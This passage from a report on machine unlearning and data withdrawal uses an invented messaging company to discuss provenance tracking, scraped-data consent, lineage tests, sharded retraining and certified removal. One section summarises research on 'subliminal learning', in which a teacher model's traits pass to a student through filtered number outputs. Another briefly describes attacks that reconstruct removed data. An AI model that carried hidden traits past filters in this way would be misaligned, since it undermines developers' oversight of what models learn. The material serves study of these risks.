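Xue tested the tool on 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia with 482,543 contributors, and simulated withdrawals by four contributors in a sample of 10,000 records. The one with the fewest records had contributed to 99, so discarding the whole dataset would have deleted 101 times as much as necessary. For the one with the most, a bot with 7,953 records, the figure was 1.3 times. Xue summarizes these results as a reduction from 101 times to 1.3 times, but the two figures belong to different contributors. They also follow directly from each contributor's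 share of the records, and they use deleting everything as the comparison, which few companies would seriously consider.

Xue's comparison with deleting whole files, which used the Linux kernel's source code, is more useful. To remove the lines written by Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, from 1,000 files, a company that deleted whole files would delete nine times as many lines as necessary. Across about 44,000 files, the figure fell to 1.3 times. Part of that drop may come from the method, because Xue had line-by-line authorship for only 1,000 of those files and used a rougher estimate for the rest.

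Even record-level deletion removes other people's work. All the records of the four Wikipedia contributors came from pages that other people had also edited. This is less of a problem for messages because most have a single author.

Tracking slowed one common data-processing program by 1.3–4.0% on the Wikipedia text and a second by 2.1–19.0%. On the kernel code, it slowed the second program by up to 41%. The tracking records added 23–33% to storage for Wikipedia. This costs little compared with a $40 million training run, though Model A's corpus is about 14,000 times larger than the largest in Xue's tests.

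Xue also tested whether a precise forget set helps with machine unlearning, using a small model and three contributors. With one unlearning method, removing a contributor's own records damaged the rest of the model less than removing the same number of random records. Perplexity on the remaining text, which is higher when the model predicts that text worse, rose from 5.0 to between 6.3 and 7.0, compared with 7.4 or 7.5 for random records. The model could still complete between half and 88% of the answers it was supposed to forget. These were single runs, and with a second method the model forgot very little whichever records Xue chose.

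The tool's main limitation for old data is that it can't be added once a dataset has been prepared. It also only passes along authorship that the source already identifies. The messaging company could still rerun its original preparation program on the archive with tracking switched on, provided it kept the program, its settings and the random numbers that controlled the shuffling. If the new files match the saved ones, the company has an index of Model A's corpus. Otherwise, it has to go back to searching for text.

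Tracking creates privacy problems of its own, because the index is a list of who wrote what. Xue suggests that operators delete names and email addresses, leave only the author codes, and keep an encrypted table elsewhere. Random codes would be safer, because the tool computes each code from the name and email address, so anyone who knows both can compute it too.

### Conflicting signals in scraped data

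The other 99.8% of Model A's corpus includes text from the web, where the company has no accounts and no record of consent. The closest thing to consent there is the notices that owners attach to their work. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) audited these notices in CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images that developers use to train image models. The audit mainly covered the English samples.

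They looked for copyright notices in captions, in text inside the images and in the data that cameras and editing programs store with a photo. They estimate that about 122 million samples in the full dataset carry such a notice. The three searches found mostly different images, so a company that checks only captions will miss most of the notices. They also labelled 955 images by hand and estimated that 9–13% of the dataset has watermarks. Their software was poor at finding these watermarks. One detector was right 97% of the time on a standard test set, but most of the CommonPool images it flagged had no watermark.

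Websites' rules on scraping were inconsistent. Among images from the 50 web domains that supplied the most, about 60% came from domains whose terms prohibit scraping. Sites also publish a robots.txt file, which lists the automated programs, or crawlers, they want to keep out. Among images from sites whose file mentioned OpenAI's crawler, 93% came from sites that banned it entirely. Among images from sites whose file had a rule for crawlers in general, only 3.9% came from sites that banned them entirely. A developer whose crawler doesn't identify itself can therefore collect images from sites that have explicitly refused AI companies.

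Some of these refusals probably came after collection. CommonPool's links come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose crawler obeys robots.txt, yet the sites hosting about 314,000 of its images now ban that crawler completely. Lee and colleagues suspect the owners added the ban after the archive had copied their pages. The dataset still links to those sites, so everyone who downloads it is sent there.

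Nobody can fully check these images against the right terms, because CommonPool stores the address of each image file but not the address of the page where it appeared. Many of the addresses belong to Amazon's storage service or similar hosts, whose terms don't show what the photographer wanted. Developers who scrape the web should therefore save the page address, the date and a copy of the robots.txt file with each record, because these may be impossible to recover later.

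### What public summaries reveal

Outsiders have to rely on what companies publish. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. They must name large public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, and state whether they trained on data from users of their own services. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their training datasets. The description must cover the sources or owners of the data, whether it includes personal information, and the period in which the developer collected it.

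The collection period is the most useful item for someone worried about retroactive consent. If the messaging company changed its terms in March 2025 and reports message data going back to 2016, it has disclosed that it trained on messages sent before the change. That may be enough for a complaint to a regulator, but neither law makes the company reveal whether it left out the 400,000 objectors or whose messages it used, so users can't learn from the disclosure whether it trained on their own.

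The documents can also be wrong. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested a research model whose published description said that duplicates had been removed from its training text, and found overwhelming statistical evidence that it was trained on the version with duplicates. The developers, who publish their data, probably made an innocent mistake. Few commercial developers allow this kind of check. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying a model's training data as an unsolved technical problem.

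### Models made from other models

Model B is easier to classify than Model C. Fine-tuning may weaken what a model has inherited from its parent but does not reliably remove it. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the parent's weights and trains a small set of extra numbers to add to them. If Model B was made this way, it can't run without Model A, so deleting every copy of A would disable it.

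Model C has no weights from Model A, its teacher, so the company has to look at the outputs from A that C trained on. If it kept them, it can search them for messages that A had memorised, but a search can't detect everything that passes between models.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. The same year, Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have produced different tokens. Masking those positions mostly removed the effect, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*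 (2026).

Later researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At the best setting, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers, up from 9%, but only when the conversation opened with the same instructions as in training. Without those instructions, the figure was about 13%. The effect disappeared when all the weights were trained instead of using LoRA. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) reports that the effect does occur when all the weights are trained, and that teacher and student need not share starting weights, training text or architecture.

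The evidence on unrelated models is mixed too. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), students from one model family picked up no animal preferences from a teacher in another, whichever family the teacher came from. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but is possible between different models if the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Skills can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, and a student acquired some of that skill from 11,000 answers to unrelated prompts.

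These experiments don't show that a private message can pass through unrelated outputs. A preference for wolves is not anyone's personal data, and 99.8% of the text that shaped Model A's habits came from elsewhere. The experiments matter more for how deletion orders are worded. If an order covers anything that "originated" in the data, a regulator could argue that Model C inherited something from the messages even if none appears in its training text, and the company could not disprove this by searching that text.

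### Testing whether one model descends from another

A company's own records are the best evidence of how it made a model. Tests are useful when those records are missing, or when a customer or competitor denies having used the model.

If both models' weights are available, a test can show very reliably whether one was fine-tuned from the other. The units inside a layer of a neural network have no natural order, so two models that started from different random weights shouldn't match unit by unit, but a fine-tune keeps its parent's order. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used this to compare 21 models in 210 pairs and correctly flagged all 69 related pairs. One of the fine-tunes had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as its parent. A developer can defeat the basic test by shuffling the units, which doesn't change the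 model's answers, so the paper adds a second test that realigns them first. But the paper defines a distilled model as independent of its teacher, so neither test would connect Model C to Model A.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's weights, so they have to compare its answers with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) used 3,000 random prompts to measure how often two models produced the same next token. It tested whether a suspected derivative agreed with its parent more often than with unrelated control models. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of those flagged were derived, and the test found 80–90% of the derived models. The false alarms were mostly models that resembled each other for other reasons, such as similar training data.

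The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of control models. With only four random controls, fewer than 10% of the flags were correct in the more varied of the two test collections. When someone already suspected a particular parent, almost every flag was correct. The messaging company's position is closer to this second case, since it would be asking only about Model A. However, Nikolić and colleagues tested models of at most 4 billion weights and assumed that nobody was trying to hide the connection.

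Kuditipudi and colleagues have a test with firmer statistics. Models memorise examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. A fine-tune inherits this pattern from its parent model, but if engineers shuffled the training data at random, an unrelated model would not be expected to show the same pattern. The researchers checked more than 40 fine-tunes against the order of their parents' training data. In all but six cases, the probability of so strong a match by chance was about one in 100 million or less. To use the test, the company would need to have saved that order, but it would not need to keep the disputed messages, since the test works on a sample and could use the other 99.8% of the data.

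The most accurate way to trace distillation requires an earlier version of the suspected student model. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much more probable each candidate teacher's answers had become between the earlier version and the later one. They picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students. When they compared raw probabilities without using the earlier version, they never identified two of the three teachers. A model trained from scratch on Model A's outputs may have no earlier version to compare.

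The alternatives are weaker or must be set up in advance. In *TokenPrint* (2026), comparing output patterns narrowed a distilled model's origin to a small group of related models but could not reliably identify the exact parent. Developers can also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to a model's text. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), detectors flagged about 80% of texts written by models distilled from a watermarked model, and about 1.4% of texts written by models distilled from an unmarked one. Such measures don't help with outputs collected before the developer introduced the measures, as *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out.

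### Evidence the company has to keep

Once the company has the list, it may not be allowed to delete everything on it. American courts expect a company to preserve evidence once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, and can penalise it for destroying files. A company with 400,000 objectors can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit early on.

The best-known conflict of this kind began in May 2025, when Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as evidence. OpenAI argued that the order made it break its privacy commitments, since it normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to keep new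 logs ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement that the court approved the following month, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

The ChatGPT users were not parties to the lawsuit, and the order overrode the deletion they had been promised. European law doesn't clearly resolve this conflict either. The GDPR's exception to erasure for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so a company ordered by an American court to keep data would probably have to rely on the exception for legal claims.

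A company in this position should store the records separately, let only a few named people open them, and log each access. It should also note which case requires the hold and delete the records when the hold ends, as the legal-hold exception in the Everalbum order required. The same applies to models. If the messaging company erased Model A as soon as people complained, it could destroy the best evidence of whether A can repeat their messages. It can instead take A out of service and keep one encrypted copy offline. The freeze should apply to that copy too, because a legal hold doesn't justify further training with it.

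### The lineage of Models A, B and C

The invented company's models descend from the messages by two routes.

```
Messages from 8 million people       Other training text
20 billion tokens (0.2%)             9.98 trillion tokens (99.8%)
              |                                |
              +---------------+----------------+
                              |
                           Model A
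                              |
              +---------------+----------------+
              |                                |
        A's weights                       A's outputs
        + fine-tuning data                     |
              |                                |
           Model B                          Model C
```

To connect an objector's request to this diagram, the company needs a record for each message. The example below uses the fingerprint and source fields from Xue's OriginBlame and adds the history of consent, which that tool does not store.

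| Field | Example | What the company uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Author code | Random code, linked to the account in a separate table | Finding everything one person wrote |
| Text fingerprint | Code computed from the message | Finding exact copies |
| Written on | 14 June 2021 | Deciding which terms applied |
| Terms then in force | Old promise: only to run the service | Deciding whether training was allowed |
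| Notice | Emailed March 2025, opened | Contract and FTC questions |
| Choice | Objected March 2025 | Separating the 1 billion tokens from the 20 billion |
| Position in corpus | File, starting token, length 20 | Building the forget set |
| Other people quoted | None found | Catching words under the wrong name |
| Outside copies | Labelling contractor | Asking others to delete |
| Legal hold | Yes, with the case name | Delaying deletion |
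| Models trained on it | A | Starting point for the list of models |

A separate register records each model's parent, method and data, who holds copies, and the date of any deletion. The message record then needs to name only Model A, because the register shows that Models B and C derive from it.

Model B goes on the affected list without any test, because the company's logs show that it started from A's weights. If a customer holds a copy, the register should say so, and the company needs a contract that lets it demand deletion. The logs alone don't show whether Model C is affected. The company should search the outputs that C trained on for long passages matching the 20 billion tokens of messages. Any match means C trained on someone's words as directly as A did. If nothing matches, C still learned from a model that the messages influenced, and whether it must be deleted depends on the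 wording of the regulator's order.

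## Retraining without the withdrawn data

Once the messaging company has its forget set, the most direct remedy is to retrain Model A without it. Computer scientists call any procedure that achieves the same result exact unlearning, and they judge edits to an existing model that take less computation by how close they come to the result of retraining.

### A formal definition

A developer who trains a model twice on the same data usually gets two different sets of weights, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) therefore compares distributions, meaning how often a procedure would produce each possible model over many runs.

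Write A for the training procedure, D for the full training set and F for the forget set, so that D∖F is the retain set. A removal procedure U takes the trained model, the data and the forget set, and returns a new model. U is exact if, for every set T of possible models:

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T] = Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T]

The one-weight toy model introduced at the start moves halfway towards each number in its data. If a coin toss decides whether the weight starts at 0 or 4, training on the 2 alone leaves it at 1 or 3 with equal probability. A procedure for removing the 8 is exact only if it also returns 1 half the time and 3 half the time.

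Full retraining meets the definition because the company ignores the old model and runs A on the retain set, which is the right-hand side of the equation. The definition applies to procedures, so nobody can confirm whether a company has met it by inspecting a single model. For example, a weight of 1 could come from retraining or from an engineer setting it by hand.

The company also has to decide whether A includes preparing the data. *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* (Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla, 2026) shows why this matters. Suppose a program drops any message that closely resembles an earlier one, and Bob's message was dropped because of Alice's. If Alice withdraws, deleting her message from the finished corpus isn't enough, because without it Bob's message would have been included. Under the selection rule the paper studies, even a record that never reached training can block others.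 In a test on 1,001 records from the question site AskUbuntu, deleting one such record let another in at 13 of 51 similarity cutoffs. If A includes preparation, exact unlearning requires the company to rerun its selection on the raw archive, which means keeping messages it chose not to train on.

### What a full run costs

*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls retraining from scratch computationally infeasible in most cases. That seems too strong, since AI companies regularly carry out full training runs, and the real objection to retraining is its price.

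Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released. Based on their percentages, two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent roughly $32 million and $27 million over a year. The $40 million invented for Model A is therefore plausible for a mid-sized developer.

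The largest training runs keep getting more expensive. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) found that costs were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year and forecast runs above $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates a factor of 3.5 a year. Poleg's chart of Epoch's data in *The price of the frontier* shows that the most expensive run up to July 2026 still cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A repeat run also uses energy, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons of CO₂ equivalent.

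Repeating a training run is cheaper than these figures suggest. Final runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and most of the rest went on experiments and other research that a company need not repeat. Computing is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, and if that continued, a $40 million run would cost about $18 million two years later. Cost is therefore the biggest problem for developers that want to retrain one of the largest models in the same year they first trained it.

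The cost of retraining is modest for small models. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained a model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens in three days, using 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, that training run would cost between $55,000 and $111,000.

### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to avoid repeating the whole run. They called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated, and it works as follows:

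1. Engineers divide the training data into separate parts, called shards, with each record in only one.
2. They train a separate model on each shard and pass no updates between the models.
3. They divide each shard into slices. They train on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2 together, and so on, saving a copy of the weights (a checkpoint) before adding each slice.
4. To answer a query, the system runs every model and combines the answers, for example by majority vote.
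5. When someone withdraws a record, the engineers go back to the last checkpoint before the slice that held it and repeat the training of that one model from there.

The result is exact because the other models never saw the record. Bourtoule and colleagues tried combining the models' answers with an extra model trained to decide which of them to trust, but this improved accuracy only modestly, and the extra model would itself need retraining whenever someone withdrew data it had learned from.

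Slicing reduces retraining less than sharding does. With four slices and equal passes over the data at each stage, the stages take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of computation, or 10 in total. Withdrawing data from the last slice requires repeating 4 units, and withdrawing it from the first requires repeating all 10. The average across the four slices is 7.5. With any number of slices, slicing reduces the retraining for one withdrawal by at most a third on average.

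The experiments used small classifiers. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, retraining after 8 withdrawals from a set of shopping records was 4.63 times faster than starting from scratch, and retraining after 18 withdrawals from a set of house-number images was 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder task with 1,000 kinds of image, retraining after 39 withdrawals was only 1.36 times faster. The share of images for which the right label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points, because each model had seen too few examples of each kind. Starting every model from one already trained on public images reduced this drop to under one point in a test with ten shards, but then only the data added afterwards could be removed quickly.

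SISA is poorly suited to a large chatbot for the same reason. A company with 20 shards would have to store 20 language models and run them all for every answer, and each would be trained on only a twentieth of the text.

### How many shards a withdrawal reaches

If engineers assign records to S shards at random, one deletion leaves a given shard unaffected with probability 1 − 1/S, and k deletions leave it unaffected with probability (1 − 1/S)^k. The expected number of shards affected by k deletions is therefore S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^k). The table applies this formula to 20 shards and assumes that Model A's $40 million is divided equally among them.

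| Randomly placed deletions | Shards reached, out of 20 | Cost of retraining them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $2 million |
| 10 | about 8 | $16 million |
| 60 | about 19 | $38 million |
| 400,000 | 20 | $40 million |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that the savings from sharding disappear at about three requests per shard. The messaging company would save less than the table suggests, because people withdraw all their messages at once. An average objector wrote 2,500 tokens, or 125 messages of 20 tokens. If the messages are assigned to shards at random, they reach practically all 20 shards, so a single objector would cost the company nearly the full $40 million. *IDSISA* (2026) describes the same problem with ten random shards, where one request often means retraining eight or nine of them. Its method groups records that people are likely to withdraw together, which cuts the number to between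 two and four.

Keeping each person's messages in one shard means that a single objection requires retraining only that shard, but this doesn't help much when 400,000 people object. The company would do better to put all the app's messages in the same shard. They make up 20 billion of the company's 500 billion training tokens, and the other 19 shards would contain none of them. The company could then handle any number of objections together by retraining one shard, at a cost of about $2 million.

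Grouping works because withdrawals are not random. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on novels by members of a romance authors' guild, who might all withdraw together. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated users in three countries with different withdrawal rates and grouped them by how likely they were to leave. The model had to be retrained on fewer records, but its accuracy was 94.4% instead of 95.7%. They also warned that grouping could make predictions less fair, because the people a model treats badly may be the most likely to withdraw.

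The guarantee may not hold when people withdraw because of something the published model did, such as repeating their phone number. Which records are withdrawn then depends on how the data happened to be split into shards, so the retrained model may no longer match one trained from scratch. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves a deletion guarantee for such cases if engineers draw the shards independently of one another. This matters little for the messaging company because most of its objectors were responding to a notice, not to the model's behavior.

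### Keeping disputed data until late in training

A company that trains a single model can still reduce the retraining needed after a withdrawal by training on the disputed data last. If Model A had trained on the other 9.98 trillion tokens first, the company could have saved a checkpoint before adding the 20 billion tokens of messages. It could then remove all the messages by returning to that checkpoint, or remove only the objectors' messages by also repeating the last stage without them, which involves at most 0.2% of the tokens. Either way, it would have to repeat any later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. The drawback is that models memorise late examples slightly better, which increases the privacy risk.

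*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) extends this idea by logging every batch, random seed and learning rate, so that engineers can replay a run from a checkpoint with blanks in place of the withdrawn records. On a model with about 2.8 billion weights, every weight from the replay matched that of a separate run with the same blanks. In a smaller model, removing the blanks and repacking the remaining text produced different weights, although the retained records were the same. Both are legitimate ways to leave data out, so a company should say which one it means.

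Replay saves much time only if the withdrawn records come late in the run. Removing one randomly placed record means repeating about half the run on average, and removing 20 means repeating about 95%. When Abdullah X removed a random 5% of the records from the larger model's training data, the replay took 3,136 seconds, against 3,183 for the original training. The messaging company would have to start again from the beginning because its 50 million objectors' messages are scattered through the corpus, and it can use this method only if it kept such a log.

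### Separate adapters

Another approach is to freeze the main model and train a small add-on on the disputed data. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) applies slicing to LoRA add-ons. Each slice of data trains the add-on for a different layer, and engineers switch off the affected add-ons when someone withdraws their data.

In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of a small language model on each user's data, added up the changes to the weights and discarded the copies. To remove a user, they repeated that person's fine-tuning with the same random seed, which reproduced the same change exactly, and subtracted it from the total. This subtraction fails in ordinary training, but it works here because every copy started from the same weights and none depended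 on anyone else's data.

Simple merging loses accuracy as the number of users grows, so Kuo and colleagues randomly chose the direction in which each weight could move before training began. This let them restore part of each user's own model without using other users' data, and they merged up to 2,500 models this way. Removing 500 Twitter users took up to 250 times less compute than with other methods of comparable accuracy, though that figure seems to be based on full retraining after every departure.

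The method requires the person's data to compute what to subtract, so a company that responds to an objection by first deleting the person's messages can no longer remove their influence. The method also cannot remove anything the starting model had already learned.

### FlexOlmo

FlexOlmo, based on the Allen Institute's 7-billion-weight model, is the most developed attempt to build a general language model with removable parts. It is a mixture-of-experts model (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), in which parts of each layer come in several versions, called experts, and a router chooses which experts process each token.

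The team first trained the base model on public web text. For each restricted dataset, they copied the corresponding part of the base model to make a new expert, then trained it on 50 billion tokens while keeping everything else frozen. The router holds a separate list of numbers for each expert, derived from that expert's data. The team built the full model by putting the experts side by side and stacking the lists. An operator can remove a dataset by deleting its expert and list, with no further training.

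"FlexOlmo: Open Language Models for Flexible Data Use" tests a model with seven added modules, called experts, each trained on a stand-in for restricted data, such as news, creative writing or Reddit posts. The Reddit set comes closest to retroactive consent, because Reddit restricted access to such data in 2023, after people had downloaded it. The average score across 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the base model to 52.4 with all seven experts. Most of the gain came from a few areas, particularly mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news articles but barely changed its performance on unrelated tasks.

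In a smaller test with three added datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 51.5, but used twice as much computing. With equal computing and half the data, the ordinary model scored 46.3. Making data removable therefore lowers performance slightly, at least for a model of this size.

Removal is exact only if the base model was not trained on the data. More generally, *FedShard* (2025) considers a model free of a person's data if the data was not in its training set and had not affected the model it started from. Shi and colleagues designed their datasets not to overlap, but they used an automatic classifier to separate news and creative writing from the public text. Any news article that the classifier missed stayed in the base model's training data, and deleting the news expert does not remove its influence. The messaging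 company could separate its own archive more reliably, but this would not exclude messages that somebody had copied onto a public web page.

An optional last step weakens the guarantee further. Shi and colleagues used the restricted data to pick out similar public documents, then adjusted the whole router on them. As a result, the remaining experts' lists still reflect the dataset to be removed. The average score without this step was 51.3, so a company that needs clean removal would lose about one point by skipping it.

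It is less clear that the design would work for teaching a model how to behave in conversation, which is probably what a company wants from private messages. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found that freezing the shared layers hurt performance when they trained experts to follow instructions and use tools. They unfroze those layers, averaged the resulting versions and trained the router on examples from every area. Their model scored 49.1 overall, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything, and they could replace one expert without retraining the others. But every dataset influences the averaged layers, so deleting an expert would not completely remove the influence of its data.

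Researchers are also working on designs for individual users. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) keeps what a system learns about each user in a separate file and out of the shared weights, so deleting the file removes it. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) does something similar for image models and argues that developers should plan for withdrawals before they train. None of these designs helps a company that has already mixed the data into one model, as the messaging company did with Model A.

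### What retraining does not fix

Retraining Model A does not change the models made from the old version. To replace Model B, the company has to fine-tune the new A on the same specialised data. To replace Model C, it would need to generate new outputs from the new A and train a new C on them.

Retraining also leaves other people's copies of the old model unchanged, and those copies reveal more about the removed data once they can be compared with the new model. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs removed text from the differences between the two models. In a test on small sets of removed text, the attack recovered 5% of the samples exactly after full retraining, and about 51% when the model was edited with one method instead of retrained.

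Retraining can expose the data of people who did not withdraw it. Suppose a service publishes the exact median of nine salaries. Four of the entries are zeros that an attacker made up, and the other five are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, so the median is 10. The attacker withdraws two zeros and the median becomes 20, then withdraws the other two and it becomes 30. The service handled each withdrawal correctly and still revealed three people's salaries. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct nearly all the training data this way. A language model's outputs reflect individual records much less precisely than a published median does, so the risk there is probably far smaller.

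The old data may also have influenced the company's choice of settings. Engineers run experiments to choose the learning rate, the mix of sources and the filters, and if those experiments used the messages, the results still shape the new model. The formal definition ignores this influence because it treats the training procedure as given. That is mostly reasonable for privacy, since nobody can recover a conversation from a learning rate. It is less satisfactory if the aim is to deprive the company of what it gained, and Paravision's quick recovery suggests that such know-how is valuable. However, a filter that the company trained on the messages is itself a model, so it belongs on the list of affected models.

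### Retraining the messaging app's models

The cost of honouring the 400,000 objections depends mostly on a decision the company made before it trained Model A. The figures below assume that cost is proportional to tokens and exclude Models B and C and any training after the messages.

| How the company trained Model A | What it has to repeat | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One model, messages shuffled in | Everything | $40 million |
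| 20 random shards | All 20 shards | $40 million |
| 20 shards, all messages in one | One shard | $2 million |
| One model, messages last | The last stage, without the objectors | $76,000 |
| Removable expert for messages | The expert, without the objectors | $76,000 or somewhat more |

The invented company shuffled the messages in, so it faces the $40 million bill whether it leaves out the objectors' 1 billion tokens or all 20 billion. If it leaves out only the objectors' tokens and a court or regulator later decides that the silent users never agreed either, it will have to pay again. Leaving out all the messages removes another 0.19% of the training data, a small loss for avoiding that risk.

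If 2 million people then gave explicit consent, the company could train a separate expert on their 5 billion tokens for about $20,000 at the same rate. If some of them later withdrew consent, it would retrain only that expert.

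## Removing data's influence without retraining

Retraining Model A without the objectors' messages would cost the messaging company $40 million. Running a training program over those messages alone would cost about $4,000 a pass, because they make up only 0.01% of the tokens. This difference makes approximate unlearning appealing. In this approach, engineers edit the existing weights so that the model behaves roughly as if it had never trained on the objectors' messages, known as the forget set. However, it is hard to show how close an edit comes to that goal.

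### Certified removal

Exact unlearning requires a removal procedure to produce each possible model as often as retraining would. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relaxed this requirement. As before, A is the training procedure, D the training data, F the forget set and U the removal procedure. U performs (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every set T of possible models:

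Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T] + δ

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T] + δ

The probability of any result after an edit can differ from its probability after retraining by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance, δ, for cases where that limit fails. If ε and δ are both zero, the removal is exact. Suppose ε is 1, δ is negligible, and a retrained model would have a 10% chance of completing a phone number correctly. An edited model would then have a chance between 3.7% and 27%, so someone who sees the number appear learns little about whether the model trained on it. If ε is 5, the factor is 148, and the guarantee means very little. A company that advertises certified removal should state its ε.

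Edited weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which each record has its own weight, which stays at zero if the record was never in the data. An edit that leaves this weight at 0.001 nearly matches retraining, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the record was there.

Their own method works for simple models such as logistic regression, whose training error, plotted against the weights, forms a single bowl. (Mathematicians call such a problem convex.) Training finds the bottom of the bowl. Removing a record changes the bowl's shape, and the method jumps from the old bottom to an estimate of the new one:

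new weights = old weights + H⁻¹Δ

Here Δ is the slope of the loss on the removed record at the old weights, and H is the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. For example, if a model's single weight settles at the average of its data, then training on 8 and 2 gives a weight of 5. The 8 contributes a slope of 5 − 8 = −3 and the curvature is 1, so removing the 8 changes the weight to 5 + (−3)/1 = 2, exactly the result of training on the 2 alone.

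For logistic regression, the update doesn't exactly match the result of retraining, and the size and direction of the error could reveal something about the removed record. Guo and colleagues hide the error by adding a random term to the training objective, so a company has to prepare for removals before it trains the model. The possible error grows with each removal.

### Why the guarantee has not reached large models

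A neural network's training error has many low points, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting weights and the order of the data, so there is no single new low point to jump to. The review *SoK* (2026) calls this a key barrier to certified removal. The calculation would also be impossibly large, because the table of curvatures has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have 49 quintillion entries.

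*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not require a convex (bowl-shaped) loss function. It first shrinks the weights to a fixed maximum size. It then trains the model a little further on the retain set, limiting the size of each update and adding random noise, until the noise masks the forget set's remaining influence. Ordinary training on the retain set then recovers lost performance. The guarantee compares the result with that of applying the same noisy procedure to a model that had never seen the forget set.

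The method was tested on two image classifiers with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, removing a random 10% of the training data at an ε of 1. The noise took the larger classifier's accuracy almost to zero, but it recovered to 40% after 10 passes over the data and to 50% after 23. Retraining took 18 and 30 passes to reach the same levels. Another test started from a larger image model trained on public data, so only the last few layers had to be cleaned. On the harder of two tasks, this saved two passes out of 34.

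The savings shrank as the accuracy target rose, so a company that wants to restore its model's full accuracy would probably save less. Koloskova and colleagues expect the noise to be a greater problem in models with many more weights, and a model with 7 billion has 350,000 times as many as the 20,000 in their experiments.

Differential privacy adds noise during the original training to limit each record's influence, which provides certified removal without changing the model later. The protection weakens as more records are removed together, and 50 million messages is a very large group. In Koloskova and colleagues' comparison, a model trained this way never exceeded 20% accuracy on the harder task, even at an ε of 50, which is far too high for a meaningful guarantee.

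A company can also lose the guarantee by choosing its settings through cross-validation, which means training with several settings and keeping whichever does best on held-out records. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022) proved in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* that the approximate methods published until then fail in this case, because the withdrawn records influenced the choice of settings and the edit leaves those settings unchanged.

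### How engineers edit a language model

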